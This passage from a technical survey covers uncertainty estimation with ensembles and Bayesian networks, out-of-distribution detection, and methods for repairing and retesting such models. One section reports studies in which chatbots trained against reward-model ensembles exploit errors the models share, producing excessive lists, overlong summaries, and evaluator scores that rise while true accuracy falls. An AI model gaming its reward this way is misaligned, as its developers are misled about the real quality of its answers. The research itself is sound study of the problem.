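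Kobayashi and colleagues mapped both sources of variance in a plane, using 300 networks with 512 hidden units each. The variance from functional noise depended on an input's distance from the data, and the variance from kernel noise depended on its angle to the data. As networks get wider, the kernel part shrinks in proportion to 1/width, but the functional part approaches a fixed value.

They then isolated each source in trained ensembles. Subtracting each member's untrained output left only kernel noise. Starting all members from the same weights and adding a different untrained network to each member's output left only functional noise. The table gives AUROCs in per cent, with the ensemble's variance as the score.

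| Network and data | Standard ensemble | Functional noise only | Kernel noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST → clothing | 97.4 | 98.8 | 92.4 |
| Fully connected, MNIST → handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 93.0 | 94.3 | 87.3 |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 55.7 | 45.5 | 55.4 |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 → scenes (LSUN) | 88.4 | 86.4 | 79.1 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 90.0 | 89.4 | 89.9 |
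| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 → scenes (LSUN) | 89.1 | 88.7 | 89.5 |

Functional noise alone was best on MNIST but did worse than guessing on SVHN with the small convolutional network. For the wide ResNet, trained with the usual classification loss, removing either source changed the AUROC by at most 0.6 points on any of five OOD datasets. Kobayashi and colleagues call the advantage of one variant significant, but they used a very loose threshold of p < 0.2. The split explains where disagreement comes from in nearly linear models, though it doesn't yet predict which source will work better on a new dataset.

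### The epistemic uncertainty hole

Larger networks can fit the same data in more ways, so one would expect them to disagree more. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) tested this in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* by varying the width of the hidden layers and the number of training examples. For each combination, they trained an ensemble of 10 networks with two hidden layers, and a Monte Carlo dropout model from which they drew 30 predictions.

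On MNIST, mutual information fell as the networks got wider. It was still higher on clothing images than on digits everywhere in the grid. On CIFAR-10, the results depended on both sizes:

| | Few training images | Many training images |
|---|---|---|
| Wide networks | Low mutual information (the "hole"); AUROC on SVHN below 50% | Detection worked well |
| Narrow networks | Higher mutual information than in the hole | Low mutual information; AUROC on SVHN below 50% |

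An ensemble of 10 ResNet-18 networks also behaved unexpectedly when trained on fewer than about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Its mutual information on familiar test images rose as the training set grew, although more data should reduce it.

These results show that mutual information can fail, but they don't show that the ensembles were overconfident. Mutual information is also low when every member has low confidence, and Fellaji and Pennerath did not report confidence on the OOD images. They trained the networks for a fixed number of passes through the data, so at the same batch size a network with 500 images would receive one-hundredth as many updates as one with 50,000. Some networks in the hole may have had low confidence because they were undertrained.

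### Does a wide network already contain an ensemble?

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) proposes an explanation for why ensemble members disagree less as the networks get wider. He first considers what happens when we divide an ensemble's members into groups and treat each group's average as a single model.

In the scoring section's example, four models give probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, and their mutual information is 0.637 nats. If the models are averaged in two pairs, each with one 0.99 and one 0.01, both pairs predict 0.5. The mutual information between the pairs is then zero, because the models disagree only within each pair. Kirsch averaged 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in the same way, in groups of 1 to 12. Larger groups had lower mutual information on SVHN and a somewhat lower AUROC.

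Kirsch hypothesises that a wide network does the same thing internally, which would make an ensemble of wide networks an ensemble of ensembles. Each wide network's layers add up the contributions of many units, much as an ensemble averages its members, so the internal differences cancel out before they reach the output.

To look for hidden members, Kirsch took a single wide network trained on MNIST and learned 10 masks, each keeping a different subset of its weights. The 10 sub-networks had nearly as much mutual information as a separately trained ensemble of the same width. This is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the procedure rewarded the masks for being different. The entropy of the sub-networks' averaged prediction was also worse at detecting clothing images than the original network's entropy. Kirsch acknowledges that the results are consistent with the hypothesis but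 don't prove it.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the collapse may do little harm to the averaged prediction. In the example with pairs, grouping removes the mutual information but leaves the average at 0.5, so a user sees the same confidence. In Kirsch's experiment with 10-network ensembles on MNIST, wider networks had lower mutual information and slightly higher AUROCs.

Kirsch also argues that infinitely wide networks all learn the same function, so their disagreement vanishes. This conflicts with the formula of Kobayashi and colleagues, in which functional noise remains at any width. Kirsch's claim holds only if the untrained networks all have the same output, such as zero.

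*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies a case like this, with models that have a fixed random hidden layer, train only the output weights and have no random starting function. It proves that averaging infinitely many such models gives the same predictions as one infinitely wide model, provided each has more hidden units than there are training examples. The variance between members is the expected squared gap between a finite model and the infinitely wide one, so it measures the effect of adding capacity and need not be large where data are missing. An earlier experimental paper, *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022), reached a similar conclusion about trained networks, finding that ensemble diversity closely tracked the improvement from using one larger network.

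### Shrinking disagreement in language models

The newest measurements come from language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement as the members' average loss minus the loss of their combined prediction. Across 72 comparisons of public models and a family of their own small models, disagreement fell slowly as model size increased. Their fitted exponents imply that a tenfold increase in parameters reduces disagreement by 17% to 37%.

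But the error that remains after combining the members fell faster, by 32% to 53% for the same increase in size. So although disagreement shrinks, it accounts for a growing share of the members' avoidable error. That share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text would be even for a perfect model.

Disagreement was also higher on specialised material, such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs, than on web text. So in these models, disagreement remained a sign of unusual input as size increased.

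### Agreement in ordinary-sized graph networks

Smaller networks can also agree too much. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules and road maps by repeatedly combining each point's values with those of its neighbours.

One task was to fill in missing traffic speeds on a road network. The table gives the negative log-likelihood, which is lower for better probabilistic predictions.

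| Model | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Same prediction everywhere, fitted to the training speeds | 1.37 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 |
| Five-network ensemble | 2.39 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 |
| GP on the road network | 0.98 |

The ensemble was much worse than a constant prediction because its members were all overconfident. It did better on other datasets. But on three classification tasks, it raised the likelihood of the correct labels by less than 1% over a single network, while ensembles trained on images typically raise it by about 20%.

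The members had different weights but computed almost the same function. When Vieira and colleagues averaged the weights into one network, that network generally performed worse than a single member, which would be unlikely if the weights had been similar.

Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement to the way these networks smooth predictions between neighbours. Members agree at the labelled points because they fit the labels. If each member's predictions also change little from one point to the next, the members can't differ much in between. Their paper proves a bound on this difference, so architecture can evidently limit disagreement as much as size does. The bound doesn't cover training, so it can't explain why the Bayesian version did better.

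### Ensembles whose members are BNNs

If point-estimate members agree too much, replacing each one with a BNN might add the missing spread. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on film reviews, molecules and two image datasets. They trained each network 30 times and built ensembles of up to 20 members. They fitted SWAG, last-layer Laplace, or a more flexible, non-Gaussian version of Laplace around each member.

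On familiar data, the benefit disappeared as the ensembles grew. The table gives each method's average log-likelihood rank among five methods, where 1 is best. The fifth method, not shown, averages each member's weights over the end of training.

| Method | 1 member | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members | 20 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deep ensemble | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| SWAG members | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
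| Last-layer Laplace members | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Flexible Laplace members | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Narrowing the posteriors around the members nearly always improved log-likelihood on the two image datasets. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that tuning each BNN separately may be part of the problem, because an average of well-calibrated models can be underconfident.

On OOD data, the BNN ensembles had a higher AUROC at every size, but with 10 or more members their lead was very small. The best approximation varied between datasets. A small ensemble of BNNs may therefore be worthwhile when memory is limited, but the OOD results give little reason to convert the members of a large ensemble to BNNs.

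### Reward models that share errors

Shared errors matter in practice when another system searches for them. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a network that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. As the chatbot learns to score higher, its answers move away from the reward model's training examples.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes. For each size, they pretrained five networks on general text from different random starts, then fine-tuned each one five times on people's preferences. All 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed about the chatbot's new answers, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs.

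Averaging five reward models did not remove the errors they all shared. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the chatbot's answers were. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the chatbot had moved into regions far from the decision boundary where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. They did not measure that distance, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

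*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that nobody can detect an error shared by every model from the scores alone. If every model scores an answer 2 points too high, the scores are the same as if the answer were 2 points better and the models were right. Finding the error requires outside evidence of the answer's quality.

Using unrelated models does not guarantee independent errors either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on school mathematics problems with evaluators from four model families. The average score kept rising after true accuracy had begun to fall.

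### Do more members or separate pretraining help?

A defender of ensembles could object that these ensembles were too small or their members too closely related. More members do give a better estimate of the disagreement. The variance among S independent members, calculated with S as the divisor, is on average (S − 1)/S of the full variance between random starts, or 80% for five members and 95% for 20. Adding members beyond that improves the estimate little, because it does not change how much models trained from different random starts differ.

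The same is true of votes. Suppose that 95% of random starts lead to a network that confidently puts an OOD input in the same wrong class. All five members of an ensemble then agree on that class 77% of the time, and all 20 members of a larger one do so 36% of the time. The larger ensemble is more likely to contain a member that disagrees, but its expected confidence in the wrong class is still about 95%.

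Shared errors also limit the benefit of averaging. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors of J members have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging reduces the error variance only as much as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members would.

| Correlation between errors | 5 members | 20 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
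| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Consistent with this, Vieira and colleagues got virtually identical results when they doubled their ensembles from five to ten graph networks. Averaging cannot remove errors that all the models share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a rate at which averaging reward models reduces the exploitation of their errors, but its bound depends on the distance between the averaged reward and the true one, which includes any shared error.

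Extra members can improve detection without increasing disagreement. Xia and Bouganis argue that each network's uncertainty score is an imperfect detector, and that averaging the scores helps because the detectors make different mistakes. This would explain why ensembles often beat single networks at recognising unfamiliar photographs even when mutual information detects them poorly.

The case for separate pretraining is stronger. Eisenstein and colleagues used their largest reward models to choose the best of several summaries. The summary chosen by a single model beat the baseline 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models from the same pretraining run and 90% for five from separate runs. But the models from separate runs still shared the preference for lists and long summaries.

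Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much shared training reduces disagreement between ensemble members. They trained one network part of the way, then continued training several copies of it on the remaining data, each in a different order. By their fitted formula, members that share the first half of training disagree 63% less than fully separate ones, and members that share the first 90% disagree 82% less. LoRA ensembles, which keep the trained network fixed and add small trainable matrices to it, had two to four times less disagreement still. An ensemble made by fine-tuning one pretrained network, such as the ImageNet ensemble of Hofman and colleagues, is therefore a poor test of what ensembles with separately trained members can do.

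### Varying width and member count

To check whether agreement between members explains an ensemble's failures, a tester can compare several ensembles on the same missed inputs:

1. Collect the OOD inputs that the original ensemble missed with high confidence, and keep this set fixed.
2. Train 20 members from separate random starts at each of three or more widths. Train every width to a similar loss, so that undertrained networks don't look like agreeing ones.
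3. For each missed input, take the two classes that the original ensemble found most probable. Record the gap between their logits in every member, then compute the mean m and standard deviation s of the gaps.
4. Record the vote share of the top class, the averaged confidence and the mutual information.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random subsets of 5 and 10 members, multiplying each variance by S/(S − 1) to make different ensemble sizes comparable.

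Vote share and logit variance have to be read together, because members can vote for the same class with very different logits.

| Votes on the missed inputs | Logit variance | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all for one class | No higher than on familiar inputs | The members have learned nearly the same function there |
| Nearly all for one class | Much higher than on familiar inputs | The members differ, but the mean gap is too large for this to affect the vote |
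| Split | High | The members disagree, so the original ensemble may have had too few members |
| Split | Low | The retrained members are close to the boundary, so the original misses may have been specific to that training run |

If the gaps roughly follow a Gaussian, the ratio m/s can be used to estimate how many members predict the same class. At m/s = 2, about 97.7% of them do, so in an ensemble of 20, on average fewer than one member predicts a different class. Adding members will not lower the ensemble's confidence much, because that requires a smaller mean gap or a larger spread between members.

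Varying the network width helps identify the source of the logit variance. If it falls in proportion to 1/width, most of it is probably kernel noise. If it levels off above zero, the random starting functions still contribute. If mutual information falls as width increases but averaged confidence stays the same, the wider networks have not made the ensemble more overconfident, and predictive entropy may be a better score than mutual information.

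## Repairing the model and testing it again

A repair helps only if it addresses the cause of the failure. Better inference, for example, does little for a network whose logits grow too fast for any realistic variance to offset. Most repairs also reduce accuracy, harm calibration or increase computing time, and some improve detection on one OOD dataset but worsen it on another. There are few independent comparisons, so most of the results below come from the researchers who proposed the repairs.

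### Adding variance that outgrows the logits

For ReLU networks that extrapolate in straight lines, Kristiadi and colleagues add a random function to each logit of a trained BNN. The function comes from a GP with mean zero. Its variance at an input with coordinates x₁, …, x_N is

σ² (|x₁|³ + … + |x_N|³) / 3N

where σ² sets the scale. If the training data lie near the origin, this variance is tiny for familiar inputs. Far away it grows with the cube of the distance, so averaged confidence tends to 1/K.

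However, confidence may start to drop only very far from familiar inputs. Suppose a two-class model has one input x and a mean logit gap of 2x, and the extension adds a variance of 0.001x³. Ignoring all other variance, the moderation formula gives a confidence of 0.88 at x = 1, 0.99996 at x = 100, 0.73 at x = 10,000 and 0.53 at x = 1,000,000. A larger σ² makes the drop begin nearer to familiar inputs, but also makes the model less certain about them.

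Kristiadi and colleagues add the same kind of variance for the outputs of the hidden layers, to have an effect nearer the data. The extension needs no retraining. Each prediction takes one extra pass through the network and a little arithmetic per layer. Accuracy fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

On uniform noise multiplied by 2,000, the extension cut the mean confidence of a Kronecker-factored Laplace network from 64.5% to 29.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 63.4% to 27.5% on SVHN. The theoretical limit is 10%, but most of the gap is probably due to sampling, because Kristiadi and colleagues averaged only ten samples per prediction. If each sample's predicted class were random among the ten classes, the most common class would account for 27.5% of the samples on average.

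The next table gives FPR95, averaged over five ordinary OOD datasets, with the expected calibration error on familiar images in brackets. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. Lower is better for both.

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8 (14.0) | 29.8 (2.8) | 15.7 (12.9) | 69.5 (4.7) |
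| With extension, tuning on familiar images only | 3.9 (15.8) | 29.6 (3.6) | 13.8 (13.1) | 65.8 (5.7) |
| With extension, tuning also on smoothed noise | 3.6 (19.6) | 24.2 (12.5) | 9.6 (15.9) | 63.0 (15.8) |
| With extension, tuning also on ImageNet photographs | 3.9 (15.8) | 39.5 (20.3) | 7.3 (18.8) | 61.0 (19.3) |

The calibration error on CIFAR-10 more than quadrupled after tuning on noise, though Kristiadi and colleagues call the loss of calibration slight. The model had become underconfident, with a mean confidence of 85.9% on familiar images and an accuracy of 94.3%. The researchers also write that tuning on ImageNet photographs improves detection further, which is true for SVHN and CIFAR-100 but not for CIFAR-10, where detection became worse than without the extension.

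The added variance depends on how far an input lies from the centre of the data, so it cannot restore missing uncertainty in a gap near that centre. If the uncertainty there was lost because the approximation treats weights as independent, an approximation that keeps some correlations is a more suitable repair. The low-rank BNN, for example, was much better than the mean-field version at recognising Guangzhou's air data.

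### Distance-aware networks and priors on functions

When the architecture or prior doesn't account for distance from the data, one option is to build distance into the model. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) does this by using distances to class centroids. A spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) keeps the softmax, fits one Gaussian per class to the trained network's features, and flags inputs whose features have low density.

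DUQ, SNGP and DDU all fail if the network maps an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one. DUQ counters this with a penalty on its scores. SNGP and DDU use spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that differences between inputs do not vanish.

Kristiadi and colleagues quote results in which DUQ's penalty raised its AUROC from 86.1% to 92.7%, with CIFAR-10 as familiar data and SVHN as OOD data, while accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. They report an AUROC of 92.6% for their own extension in this comparison, but their detailed results give 95.8% for SVHN and 92.6% for scenes, so they probably copied the wrong number.

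The DDU paper compared all three methods on the same dataset pair, using a ResNet-50. DDU and a five-network ensemble both reached about 94.8%, an ordinary network 93.8%, and DUQ and SNGP about 93.1%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, DDU led with 87.3%, ahead of the ensemble at 83.4% and the ordinary network at 81.3%. But with VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU reached only 89.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.8% for the ensemble.

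DDU needs only one network at test time, so it takes much less computation than an ensemble. However, it does not change the softmax probabilities. A user who looks only at those probabilities may still see 99% confidence on an image that DDU's density score flags.

Another option is to choose a prior over functions that is uncertain away from the data. The ridgelet prior does this by approximating a chosen Gaussian process, but like similar methods, it works only over a range of inputs picked in advance. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate it with a tanh network of 3,000 hidden units.

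Changing the activation function avoids having to pick a range. A very wide hidden layer of cosine units has nearly the same kernel as an RBF GP, except close to the origin. With RBF units, the prior variance shrinks far from the centre, and uncertainty falls towards the edges of D'Angelo and Henning's map. They can justify these choices mathematically only for very wide networks on low-dimensional regression problems, not for large image classifiers.

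### Pushing ensemble members apart

If ensemble members agree too much, the obvious repair is to make them differ. Anchored ensembles, already tried on two moons, are one way to do this. Repulsive ensembles, which penalise members for having similar weights, are another. *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023) compares both with a plain ensemble and with its own method, DARE, using five networks per ensemble. The table gives AUROCs in per cent.

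| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | Clothing → CIFAR-10 | Clothing → MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.9 | 86.4 | 89.7 | 62.7 |
| Anchored | 91.0 | 86.5 | 88.8 | 68.7 |
| Repulsive | 91.2 | 86.4 | 90.1 | 70.9 |
| Plain, with squared error | 85.9 | 77.7 | 96.5 | 93.0 |
| DARE | 92.6 | 82.7 | 97.7 | 97.4 |

Anchoring and repulsion made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that all members shared the features of a pretrained ResNet and differed only in the layers on top. The gains of 6 and 8 points when models trained on clothing images were tested on MNIST are uncertain, because results varied by about 6 points between runs. The graph networks also showed that different weights do not guarantee different functions.

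DARE rewards large weights only while a network's training loss is below a chosen threshold. The idea is that large weights can remain only where they do not disturb the training predictions. These weights are attached to hidden units that respond weakly to familiar inputs, so an unfamiliar input that activates one of those units produces a large, unpredictable output.

As a simplified example, suppose a hidden unit has a typical activation of s on the training data and its output weight has variance v. Under squared error, this variance raises the average training loss by s²v. If the training objective also rewards larger variance with a term (λ/2) log v, the optimal variance is v = λ/(2s²). With λ = 0.02, a unit with s = 1 gets a weight variance of 0.01, and one with s = 0.1 gets a variance of 1. On familiar inputs, each contributes 0.01 to the variance of the prediction. An unfamiliar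 input that raises the second unit's activation to 1 raises its contribution 100-fold, to 1.

DARE failed when de Mathelin and colleagues applied it directly to softmax classifiers, because larger weights produce larger logits, which raise confidence. They removed the softmax, trained with squared error, and scored each input by how far the outputs were from 1 for one class and 0 for the others. This change alone accounts for 30 of the 35 points that DARE gained over the plain ensemble when the models were trained on clothing images and tested on MNIST digits. DARE was also worse than the plain ensemble at telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, and it lost 2 points of accuracy on clothing.

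The regression results are more encouraging. The task was to count vehicles in traffic-camera images, and the OOD images came from cameras absent from the training data. DARE reduced the negative log-likelihood from 6.04 to 3.64 on the unfamiliar cameras but raised it from 1.03 to 1.18 on familiar ones. On images blurred by water drops, DARE did slightly worse than the plain ensemble (2.33 against 2.25).

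A related method keeps one trained network and learns how widely its weights can vary around their trained values. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023) calls this method maximum weight entropy. Training minimises the average loss minus a reward for the entropy of the weight distribution. On the two moons dataset, the method's predictions were uncertain in the empty areas where those of a deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout were certain. The method also finished in the top three in every configuration of its developers' benchmark, against more than thirty competitors.

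Both methods work without OOD examples, and both by design keep large or variable weights on units that familiar inputs barely use. Unconstrained weights of this kind made HMC inaccurate on corrupted images, so a tester should check accuracy under covariate shift before adopting either method.

### Rewarding disagreement on unlabelled inputs

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, control disagreement directly. Their method, D-BAT, trains the first network normally. The second network has to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on a set of unlabelled OOD inputs. If the two networks give the first class probabilities p₁ and p₂, the penalty for agreeing on an input is

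−log( p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ )

If both networks give a probability of 0.99, the penalty is 3.9. If the first stays at 0.99, the penalty falls to 0.69 when the second gives 0.5, and to 0.02 when it gives 0.01. The method therefore encourages the networks to contradict each other confidently, which brings their averaged confidence close to 0.5.

In one experiment, Pagliardini and colleagues tested inputs far from the decision boundary. They trained pairs of networks to separate handwritten zeros from ones, then blended a zero and a one pixel by pixel using the formula t × one + (1 − t) × zero. The real zero is at t = 0 and the real one at t = 1, with the boundary between them. They varied t from −1 to 2 to include inputs beyond the real digits on each side. An ordinary ensemble was uncertain only near the boundary, whereas a D-BAT ensemble was also uncertain beyond both digits. All the ensembles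 had an accuracy of about 99%.

The unlabelled data in that experiment were the digits 2 to 9, some of them randomly cropped, so the uncertainty carried over to a different type of image. A second experiment used five CIFAR-10 classes as familiar data, the other five as unlabelled data, and CIFAR-100 for testing. A plain ensemble's confidence on the test images was often above 90%, while D-BAT's was mostly below 70%. D-BAT's accuracy was 91.2%, against 92% for the plain ensemble. The second experiment is weaker evidence of transfer because the unlabelled and test photographs are similar.

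Accuracy on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer, shows more clearly how much the choice of unlabelled data matters. A single ordinary network was 80.3% accurate on images from a new hospital. The better of the two D-BAT networks reached 93.1% using unlabelled images from that hospital, but 88.8% using unlabelled images from a different one.

Pagliardini and colleagues also describe how a bad choice of unlabelled images can defeat the method. If these images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second network can learn to recognise them and reverse its answer only on them. It then satisfies the penalty without learning a new way to classify anything, and may agree with the first network on every other kind of OOD input.

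### Bayesian networks for small training sets

A BNN may help most when there is little training data. Raina and Schmah compared BNNs with ordinary networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the BNN's prior for each weight was a mixture of a narrow and a wider Gaussian. On CIFAR-10, the prior was centred on weights from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and the ordinary network also started from ImageNet weights. The AUROCs below use the entropy of each model's prediction and are averages over four OOD datasets.

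| Familiar data | Training images | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: BNN | AUROC: ordinary | AUROC: BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 500 | 84.2 | 92.6 | 46.8 | 85.8 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 88.3 | 95.2 | 73.3 | 91.8 |
| MNIST | 5,000 | 97.0 | 97.9 | 79.4 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 86.1 | 88.0 | 90.5 | 91.2 |

The gain on MNIST is large, but the BNN was also a much better classifier on the two smallest training sets. Some of the improvement may therefore come from less overfitting. A stronger weight penalty or an ensemble might also reduce overfitting, but Raina and Schmah tested neither. The BNN's advantage almost disappeared on CIFAR-10, where both models had good pretrained weights available.

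They also proposed a score that averages the logits over the posterior and measures how close an input's logits are to those of its nearest training examples, overall and within each class. With 1,000 MNIST images, it raised the average AUROC from 91.8% to 93.8%. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse than predictive entropy, and the largest averaged logit performed best. Scoring took 0.03 to 0.12 seconds with the BNN, which drew 500 samples per prediction, and 0.002 to 0.03 seconds with the ordinary network.

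Trying another score is cheaper than any of these repairs and can also help, as the credal score did for the ten-network ensemble.

### Training or tuning on sample OOD data

Developers can also train the model to give every class equal probability on OOD examples, an approach called outlier exposure. This acts directly on the output, so it can lower confidence whatever the cause of the failure. But any set of examples covers only a small part of what could be OOD.

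Kristiadi and colleagues tuned the infinite-feature extension both with and without smoothed noise, which helps show how far the benefit carries over. They made this noise by shuffling the pixels of training images, blurring the result and changing its contrast. The table gives FPR95 for each OOD dataset.

| OOD data | CIFAR-10, without noise | CIFAR-10, with noise | CIFAR-100, without noise | CIFAR-100, with noise |
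|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 25.1 | 23.3 | 78.2 | 79.7 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 42.9 | 40.0 | 73.7 | 75.7 |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 58.2 | 54.7 | 78.3 | 79.1 |
| Clothing | 34.5 | 16.4 | 58.6 | 38.7 |
| Uniform noise | 2.2 | 1.7 | 24.0 | 29.6 |

On CIFAR-100, tuning on smoothed noise improved detection only for images of clothing. It made detection slightly worse on all three photographic datasets, and worse even on uniform noise. The average still improved, falling from 62.6% to 60.6%, but only because the gain on clothing was so large.

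Rewarding ensemble members for disagreeing on uniform noise also had little effect on real images. On the four dataset pairs de Mathelin and colleagues tested, it changed the plain ensemble's AUROC by between −1.9 and +0.4 points.

Calibration can also worsen. Kristiadi and colleagues reproduce results from their earlier work in which outlier exposure raised the calibration error of a CIFAR-100 network from 8.1% to 25.0%. Hein and colleagues' method of training against worst-case noise raised it only to 10.1%, and slightly lowered the error on MNIST.

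### The retest

The developer of a repair usually knows which inputs the original model got wrong, and it is easy to keep adjusting until those particular inputs look better. A retest should therefore follow a fixed order:

1. Before repairing anything, write down the main score, the threshold rule, the OOD datasets and the number of training runs. Prepare a control as well, by dividing the original model's logits by a constant that gives it the same mean confidence on familiar inputs as the repaired model.
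2. Repair a small two-dimensional version of the problem and map it. Check the gap between the classes, the area far out along the boundary, and the areas far out on each side.
3. Plot averaged confidence against distance for the full model, and mark where real inputs end. Use many samples or members, since ten of them cannot show a confidence of 10% unless they split their votes evenly.
4. Test on OOD datasets that played no part in training or tuning, including types of image unlike the tuning data. Report each dataset separately, with mean confidence as well as AUROC or FPR95.
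5. Inspect the most confident misses. Count how many of the original misses remain and how many are new.
6. Measure accuracy and calibration on familiar data again, and accuracy on corrupted data.

D'Angelo and Henning suggest a check that would be useful in step 5, which is to sample the inputs with the lowest model uncertainty and see whether they resemble the training data. If the model assigns low uncertainty to meaningless inputs, it has failed, however well it did on the chosen datasets. In two dimensions, a tester can draw random points and keep the ones with low uncertainty. Random images would almost never be useful, so the tester would need to search step by step for images with low uncertainty.

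| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Confidence on OOD inputs is no lower than the control's | The repair has only lowered confidence in general |
| The map is uncertain far out but confident in a gap between clusters | The repair has fixed extrapolation, and the approximation or prior still needs attention |
| Confidence falls only beyond the range of real inputs | The repair works in theory but will make little difference in use |
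| Detection improves on the tuning data but not on new datasets | The model has learned to recognise the tuning data |
| Detection improves, but confidence on OOD inputs stays high | The score is useful as a warning, but users should not rely on the stated confidence |
| The remaining confident misses have features like those of familiar inputs | Extrapolation is no longer the main problem, and the network needs features that separate these inputs |
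| Detection improves, but calibration gets worse | The benefit has a cost on familiar inputs, and any recalibration means repeating steps 3 to 5 |
| The gain is smaller than the variation between training runs | The experiment has not shown that the repair works |

A single repair can produce several of these results. On MNIST, the infinite-feature extension, tuned on smoothed noise, cut mean confidence on uniform noise from 95.7% to 15.1%, and the share of noise images that the detector missed fell from 99.7% to zero. On handwritten letters, mean confidence fell from 62.7% to 49.4%, but the share missed hardly changed, from 23.3% to 21.7%. The extension repaired the extrapolation, but many letters still looked too much like digits for the detector to flag.
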